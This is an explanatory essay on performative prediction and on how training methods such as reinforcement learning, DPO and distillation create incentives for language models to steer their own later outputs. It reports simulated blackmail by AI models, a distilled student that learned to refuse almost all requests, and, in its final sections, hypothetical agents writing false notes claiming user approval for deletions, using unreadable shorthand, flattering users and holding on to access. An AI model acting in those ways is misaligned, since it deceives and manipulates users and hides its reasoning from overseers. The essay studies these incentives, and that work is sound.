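−(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.056 nats

With either forecast, the bank fails as often as the model predicted. But a model scored on what happens after publication does much better if its forecast starts the run. Training on old records doesn't reward this, because those banks have already failed or survived.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of predictions that influence their targets. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes after people act on a model with weights θ. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest possible loss when each model is evaluated on the distribution it produces. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on its own D(θ) when that distribution is held fixed, so retraining on it would leave the model unchanged.

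Both bank forecasts, 10% and 99%, are stable under retraining. If the model starts at 10%, 10% of banks fail, and retraining keeps the forecast at 10%. If it starts at 60%, the forecast causes runs, 99% of banks fail, and retraining moves the forecast to 99%, where it stays. Only the 99% forecast is optimal, but the starting point determines which one the model reaches, because retraining never compares the two and selects the easier one.

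An optimal forecast doesn't have to be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q when the model gives heads a probability of q (in their notation, μ = ε = 0.2 and x = 1, so the probability is 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5)).

The stable prediction is 0.75, which matches the true frequency and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal prediction is 0.83. Heads then comes up only 77% of the time, so the prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.1833.

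Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a point close to the optimum if the loss function has a suitable shape and outcomes change only slightly when the model changes. The depositor example doesn't meet the second condition, since moving the forecast from 49% to 50% raises the chance of failure by 89 percentage points.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that historical data can't settle how a pretrained language model would respond if asked for such a forecast. Training gave the model no reason to consider its own influence. It also gave the model no reason to ignore that influence, because the training text contains no case where one of the model's predictions should have changed the outcome and didn't. The model's response depends on how it generalises, and the text contains many examples of people who consider how others will react to their forecasts.

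Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that looks for an answer that will come true and prefers the one it can be surest of. It could do this without caring about future predictions, because an answer it is 99% sure of is a better answer to the present question than one it is less sure of. On a larger scale, such a model would favour futures that are easy to predict, and they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

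Training on a predecessor's text comes a little closer to this situation. Suppose the data include an earlier model's forecast of a 99% chance that the bank will collapse, followed by news that it did. Learning that such forecasts come before collapses is ordinary prediction, and the new model would learn the same thing from a famous economist's forecasts. It would go beyond ordinary prediction if it recognised the forecaster as nearly identical to itself and concluded that its own answers have the same influence. Hubinger and colleagues mention that data shaped by a close predecessor can contain something like self-reference, but they don't work out how strong the effect would be.

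They consider asking the model about a world where nobody reads its answer, as with a counterfactual oracle. They conclude that this world should probably contain no powerful AIs, because other AIs might still predict what the model would have said and act on it. The Scientist AI design instead involves asking what would follow from each possible answer.

Checking a model's accuracy after release wouldn't reveal that its forecasts cause harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, and the model separates short survivors from long ones even better than before.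 For a self-defeating forecast, Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a model that warns which patients are likely to return to hospital. Staff follow up with those patients and keep some of them at home, so the model looks less accurate because its warnings helped.

### Does closing the loop create the incentive?

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) expect this kind of feedback to change what language models are. They start from *active inference*, a neuroscience theory that animals reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense either by revising their predictions or by acting to make them come true. They argue that language models already resemble systems that work this way, except that a model rarely observes the effects of what it writes.

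People publish a model's output, carry out plans that include it, feed it into other software and pick up ideas from it, and some of the results end up in later training text. In 2023 this loop took a year or more. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to shorten it, moving from training on web pages that contain a predecessor's output to fine-tuning on users' conversations, and then to updating a model continuously as people respond to it. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their own predictions, even if nobody intended this.

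The argument is weakest where it infers an incentive from feedback. An animal learns to act because its actions are rewarded, whereas pretraining on a predecessor's text only revises predictions to fit a world that the predecessor has already changed. The bank forecaster had a closed loop, yet retraining never moved its forecast from 10% to 99%. For that, the loop would also need a credit path, selection among models or texts, or a model that already generalised in the wrong way. Continuous updating could supply the credit path if it treated users' responses as a reward for what the model had said. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough to identify with each other.

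### Text about AI changes how AIs behave

A model's writing can affect its successors more directly if it describes what AIs are like. *Alignment Pretraining* trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus model-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Each base model then had to predict what an AI assistant would choose in thousands of dilemmas, some of which resembled those in the added documents.

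| Training text | Bad choices in dilemmas like those in the documents | Bad choices in other dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the ordinary model and the one with good examples persisted after fine-tuning. When both were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time on the first kind of dilemma, and the one with good examples did so 9% of the time.

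Anthropic found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in simulations. They concluded that the models' safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a base model on model-written documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. After the same chat training as before, the blackmail rate was 19% instead of 65%. Improvements from documents of this kind also lasted through reinforcement learning.

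Such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values.

We'd expect these results from a predictor that acts like the kind of AI its training text describes. No model in these experiments gained anything by influencing a successor. But the results show that text written by one model can influence later models, so a model with aims of its own could try to use that influence. A trait could also spread without any aim if models that had it tended to describe AIs as having it.

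The evidence that bad behaviour would spread this way is weaker than the evidence for good behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of bad choices by only six points, and had no effect on choices in dilemmas unlike those in the documents. After fine-tuning, the model trained on these documents made bad choices less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

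## Which kinds of fine-tuning bring the incentive in?

Fine-tuning brings in a steering incentive only if it has a credit path, meaning that the update for an earlier token depends on what followed it. Training on the model's own text doesn't supply one by itself. To classify a method, we need to ask who wrote the tokens and whether there is a credit path.

### A two-token answer

Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 23?" and answers with an opening word and a number. People open with "Exactly" 20% of the time and "About" 80% of the time, and the model has learned these frequencies. After "Exactly", it writes the right number, 391, 90% of the time. After "About", it tends to round, as people do, and writes 391 only 40% of the time. Half of its answers are therefore right (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5).

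The last column of the table gives the average push on the raw score for "Exactly" at the start of training. The methods use different units, so the sizes can't be compared across methods. A push of zero means the method gives no credit for the number that follows. In the two distillation rows, the teacher model uses each opening word as often as the student does, but writes 391 after either one 90% of the time.

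| Method | Who wrote the tokens? | Does an earlier token's update depend on what followed? | Push on "Exactly" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training on human demonstrations | People | No | 0 |
| On-policy distillation, scored token by token | The model | No | 0 |
| On-policy distillation, scored over the whole text | The model | Yes, on later disagreement with the teacher | +0.12 |
| Training on the model's own best-rated samples | The model | Yes, through the choice of samples | +0.16 |
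| Preference optimisation | The model, other models or people | Yes, through the choice of the better response | +0.016 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole outputs | The model | Yes, on the reward for the finished text | +0.08 |

Supervised training on demonstrations is teacher forcing on a smaller dataset. The demonstrations and the model both open with "Exactly" 20% of the time, so on average training doesn't push the model to use that opening more or less often, even though answers that begin with it are more often right.

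Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The push toward an opening word is its probability times the difference between the average reward after that word and the overall average. For "Exactly", that is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08. The reward depends on the number, but training makes "Exactly" more likely because 391, the right answer, tends to follow it. Training also makes 391 more likely after "About". If the model eventually gets the number right equally often after both words, the push on the opening disappears.

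When a developer trains a model on its best samples, selecting the data supplies the credit path. The training itself looks like teacher forcing, since the model learns to predict the right answers token by token. In the example, 36% of the right answers open with "Exactly" (0.18 out of 0.5), so the push is 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16, which is the reinforcement learning push divided by the share of answers kept. At the start of each round, the two methods always push in the same direction because both average the same gradients over the right answers.

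Some versions of preference optimisation train a reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and then use reinforcement learning. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the whole preferred response relative to the rejected one. If each pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the model, "Exactly" opens 36% of the preferred answers and 4% of the rejected ones. With a typical setting of 0.1 for β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, the push towards opening with "Exactly" is 0.1 / 2 × (0.36 − 0.04) = 0.016. DPO doesn't identify which token made a response better. If both responses begin with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel, and credit starts at the first word that differs.

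DPO works the same way even if another model wrote both responses, so a method can have a credit path without training on text the model wrote.

Developers often combine these methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the stages behind Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Supervised training used about 2.3 million reasoning traces, DPO about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning about 105,000 prompts with checkable answers. The reasoning traces came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had both learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so Olmo could pick up habits that a credit path had produced in them. If a teacher model uses certain openings because of their effects on later text, a student trained to imitate it will use them too, even if nothing in the student's own training rewards those effects.

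### Distillation with and without later credit

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student model write each text and then trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. They did not pass gradients back through the sampling. This made training stable and reduced the compute it needed, but it also meant that training did not credit the student's choice of a token for lowering the loss at later positions.

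Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* makes the same choice, optimising only the next token, "with no consideration for future tokens". In one example, a student model treats a question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead the student astray, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. A reward based on the final answer would instead penalise everything before it because the result was wrong.

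This kind of training can be very effective. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, which scored 74.4% on a mathematics contest with on-policy distillation and 67.6% with reinforcement learning, which took about ten times as much computing time. The company also tried giving some credit for later tokens and found no improvement.

The formula for the loss does not always show whether a credit path exists. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the expected loss in this kind of distillation can equal the reverse KL divergence over whole texts, even though the update is only a "semi-gradient" that leaves out the credit path. Two training programs could therefore report the same loss even if only one of them rewards steering.

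Developers can also give later tokens partial weight. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) describes a discount factor γ, which multiplies the score of a token k steps later by γᵏ. When γ is 0, only the current token's score counts, and when γ is 1, every later token counts fully. When γ is 0.9, a token ten steps later counts for 35% and one fifty steps later for about 0.5%, so the incentive to steer later text can be strong within a sentence but almost absent over a page.

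Fu and colleagues report that most current implementations leave later tokens out of each token's score. One reason is that including them makes the gradient noisier. Their upper bound on the gradient's variance grows with the square of the text's length when tokens are scored separately, and with the fourth power when each score includes later tokens. Doubling the length multiplies the bound by 4 in the first case and by 16 in the second. If someone solved the noise problem, developers could include later tokens and bring the incentive back.

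Fu and colleagues show that token-by-token distillation can fail when a student gets stuck in a loop. Once the context is repetitive, the teacher predicts more repetition too, so training does little to discourage the loop. But the method doesn't reward the student for entering the loop to make later agreement with the teacher easier.

Fine-tuning that scores whole texts can bring the incentive in. Strauss and colleagues, whose "future agreement bias" came up earlier, trained a Qwen3 student model with 1.7 billion parameters to match a teacher with 8 billion. They used 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. The student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's when training scored each token separately, but it refused nearly all requests, both harmful and benign, when training scored whole texts.

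A refusal is short and formulaic, so once it begins, the student and teacher have little to disagree about. A helpful answer can continue in many ways, which gives them more chances to disagree. The student therefore gains by starting a refusal, even when the teacher would have answered. Noisier gradients could also make training worse, but they wouldn't by themselves explain the shift towards refusal that the theory predicts. The result also held for a pair of Gemma models. It is the most direct evidence here that adding a credit path can make a language model choose openings based on what will follow, although the student was trained to agree with the teacher, not to be predictable as such.

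The same paper includes a cleaner test, in which a student must make fifteen left-or-right choices to reach a target. The teacher goes left with probability 0.9999 at each step, but chooses at random after a wrong first choice. A student that starts out choosing at random disagrees with the teacher by about 55 nats over the remaining steps if its first choice is correct, and by zero if it is wrong. With whole-text scoring, the student soon made the wrong first choice almost every time. It corrected this only after learning the later steps.

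That correction is possible because the teacher's distribution is still optimal for a student with enough capacity to match it. In Di and colleagues' formula, the factor for later continuations is always 1 when there is only one teacher, so the best next-token probabilities are the teacher's. In our example, whole-text scoring first pushes "Exactly" above 20%, but once the student matches the teacher's probabilities after both words, the optimum for "Exactly" is 20% again. A student too small to match the teacher may never return to 20%.

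A reward for the finished text provides no such target. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a combined objective that weights the reward by 1 − α and distillation by α. When α is below 1, the reward introduces a credit path even if distillation does not.

### Do tuned models prefer text they can predict?

In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning leads models towards text whose continuation they can predict. They compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback or related methods. The tuned models had a higher loss on every kind of text tested, from scientific papers and news to conversations with chat assistants. Further training on each kind of text didn't remove the gap.

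On their own writing, the tuned models gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human writing, the tuned models' predictions were slightly less certain than the base models'.

Li and colleagues then collected 100 responses from each model to each of 80 short prompts. Tuned models usually produce less varied text, so the researchers used stricter top-p sampling for the base models (0.7 instead of 0.9) to make the variety of short phrases similar. Even so, the tuned models' most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the responses on average, and about a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 words. (The "words" here are tokens.)

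The repeated passages tended to come in the same order. The researchers aligned the responses with a program for comparing genetic sequences and looked for *anchor spans*, passages of at least 30 characters that appear at the same point in at least 20% of the responses. When a tuned model explained the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its responses followed the same sequence of anchor spans, with varied text between them. The base model's responses had no such shared sequence.

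Their explanation comes close to describing a steering incentive. A model that has to write a long, good answer can't plan well if it can't predict what it will write next, so it does better by returning to familiar passages from which it can reliably continue. In support, they found that a linear predictor could read upcoming tokens more accurately from a tuned model's activations than from a base model's when each model continued its own text. But we'd also expect this result if the tuned model's text were easier to predict for some other reason.

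Later studies support parts of this account. Yang and colleagues found that tuned Llama models typically had two to five times fewer plausible next tokens than their base versions, and about ten times fewer at the start of some responses. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion and other repeated games. The base model's predictions correlated better with the decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same plain prompt, the base models still did better in five times as many comparisons as the tuned models.

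However, tuned models did better on single-round games and on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to predict what people approve of or what theory recommends, and that these predictions are accurate until players start bluffing and retaliating. This could explain why tuned models lose predictive accuracy, even if they have no preference for predictable text.

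The stronger objection is that most of the narrowing happens in supervised training, before preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measured how similar in meaning a model's responses were across 100 prompts. After supervised training they were already very similar, often reading as paraphrases of each other, and the later stages added only a little. *The One-Word Census* (2026) also found that most of the narrowing happened in supervised training, in every set of models with checkpoints from each stage. When asked to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 tries. The model chose it 14% of the time after supervised training, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Part of the change during supervised training may come from the model learning to answer questions.

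Supervised training has no credit path, so most of this narrowing doesn't need one. Token-by-token distillation can also narrow a model's output. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes a bias towards common next tokens that arises even though the teacher doesn't account for how each token relates to later ones.

Li and colleagues' anchor spans are therefore consistent with a steering incentive but don't establish one. Similar ideas aren't the same as long passages repeated in a fixed order, and no one seems to have measured anchor spans after each stage of training. The Olmo 3 family would be good to measure first, because six of its models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If those models developed anchor spans and a base model trained only on varied human demonstrations did not, that would be much better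 evidence that the credit path causes them.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

A base model is not trained purely by teacher forcing if developers use reinforcement learning during pretraining. In one approach, the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next word of an existing text, and the reward depends on how well it predicts that word.

The model gave "your" a probability of 0.15 after "So long and thanks for". Suppose it first writes that the speaker is probably thanking someone for their help, and this raises the probability to 0.60. If the reward is the reduction in log loss, the reasoning gets a reward of ln(0.60 / 0.15), or 1.39 nats. The reasoning tokens are rewarded for how they changed the model's own context, so this is a steering incentive by our definition.

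The model still can't change the word it has to predict. It gains by understanding the text better, and writing something that made "all" more likely would lower the reward. The incentive would be more worrying if the model also wrote the text on which its predictions were scored. Even in the safer version, a "base model" could be one that had received credit for the later effects of its words.

### Soft tokens

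Training with *soft tokens* can also create a credit path without sampling. A soft token is a blend of several tokens' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Because the blend changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, ordinary backpropagation can carry a later loss back to an earlier output.

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) uses soft tokens but blocks this path. The method first runs the model on the true text and records its probabilities at each position. It then mixes each true token with the model's prediction for that position, and trains the model to predict the original text from the mixture. With a weight of 0.1 on the prediction, the input for "your" in our sentence is 91.5% "your", 4.4% "all", 3.3% "the" and 0.8% "that".

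The model's earlier output now affects its later input, as in scheduled sampling. But the program treats the recorded probabilities as constants, so the loss on "help" can't change them. Otherwise, the model might learn to put a little probability on an unrelated word as a signal it could use later. Moving 1% of the probability to that word would raise the loss there by about 0.01 nats, and training would favour the change if it reduced later loss by more than that. This would be Oesterheld's example of a number hidden in the decimals, with the missing gradient restored.

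Some fine-tuning methods let the loss on later tokens train the model's earlier outputs. CoCoNut, which Fahes and colleagues use for comparison, replaces written reasoning with a series of internal activations that the model feeds back to itself. No loss applies to these activations directly, so training shapes them only through their effect on later tokens, with gradients passing back through every step.

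So far this has worked poorly on ordinary language models. On a set of school maths problems, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model got 44.7% right after standard supervised training, 49.3% with soft teacher forcing and 13.6% with CoCoNut. CoCoNut's activations, when translated into their nearest tokens, were mostly repeated symbols. Developers currently have little reason to prefer the open path, at least for models of this size, but a version that worked would let models pass information to their later steps in a form people can't easily read.

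*Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues, 2026) presents a borderline case. A student model predicts several tokens at once, and a teacher model scores them. If a text could continue "panda bamboo" or "lion meat", a model that chose the two words independently would often write "panda meat". In the paper's basic objective, the teacher's probability for the whole phrase multiplies the update to each word, so "panda" gets more credit if "bamboo" follows. But the student predicts both words in one pass, so the first isn't an input to the second, and the context returns to the true text before the next prediction. The objective therefore rewards words for fitting together within a phrase, but gives no credit for effects beyond it.

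### Notes that a model writes for itself

An AI agent working on a long task may run out of room in its context. A common solution is for the agent to write a summary and continue from it after the earlier record is deleted. If developers then reward the agent for completing the task, the summary affects the reward only by changing what the agent does after reading it.

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and has discovered that a test fails because of a time-zone error. It finishes the repair 70% of the time if its summary includes this finding, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning will make the agent more likely to include the finding, which is a clear case of steering and is what the developers want.

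The same reward would favour a false note that helped. The summary might record that the user had approved deleting some old files, when the user had only mentioned them. If the agent finishes more tasks after reading this, and the reward doesn't penalise the deletion, training makes such notes more common. The reward also doesn't require that people can understand the notes. An abbreviation that only the model can interpret would get the same reward as a clear sentence.

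Developers can choose how much later work a summary gets credit for. If they score each stretch of work separately and give the summary no credit for later work, this incentive disappears, but the agent also has less reason to write useful notes. They could instead score the summary on its accuracy as well as the result, which would keep the incentive but penalize false notes more.

### Where the credit ends

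Steering within a task is often just competent work. A model chooses words for their effects when it picks a reliable method, writes out intermediate steps or asks a user what they meant. Removing the credit path from later results to earlier words would make these skills harder to reinforce.

The incentive to steer extends only to the end of the episode being rewarded. If the reward covers one maths solution, nothing that happens after the solution can affect the update, so the model receives no reward for preserving itself, gaining influence over its next user or making future problems easier. An outer loop could still select for such effects, and a model might generalise from steering within tasks to caring about what happens afterwards, but either would need a separate explanation.

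The incentive therefore depends on what counts as one task. If the reward covers a whole conversation, the credit path passes through the user's replies. An assistant can earn a better rating by asking a useful question early on, or by flattering the user into being less critical. If the reward covers a week of work in a company, the path passes through colleagues, files and other AI systems, and keeping access to them until the end of the week can raise the reward. The same term in the gradient reinforces all of these behaviors, and the developers' choice of reward determines which ones earn a higher reward.
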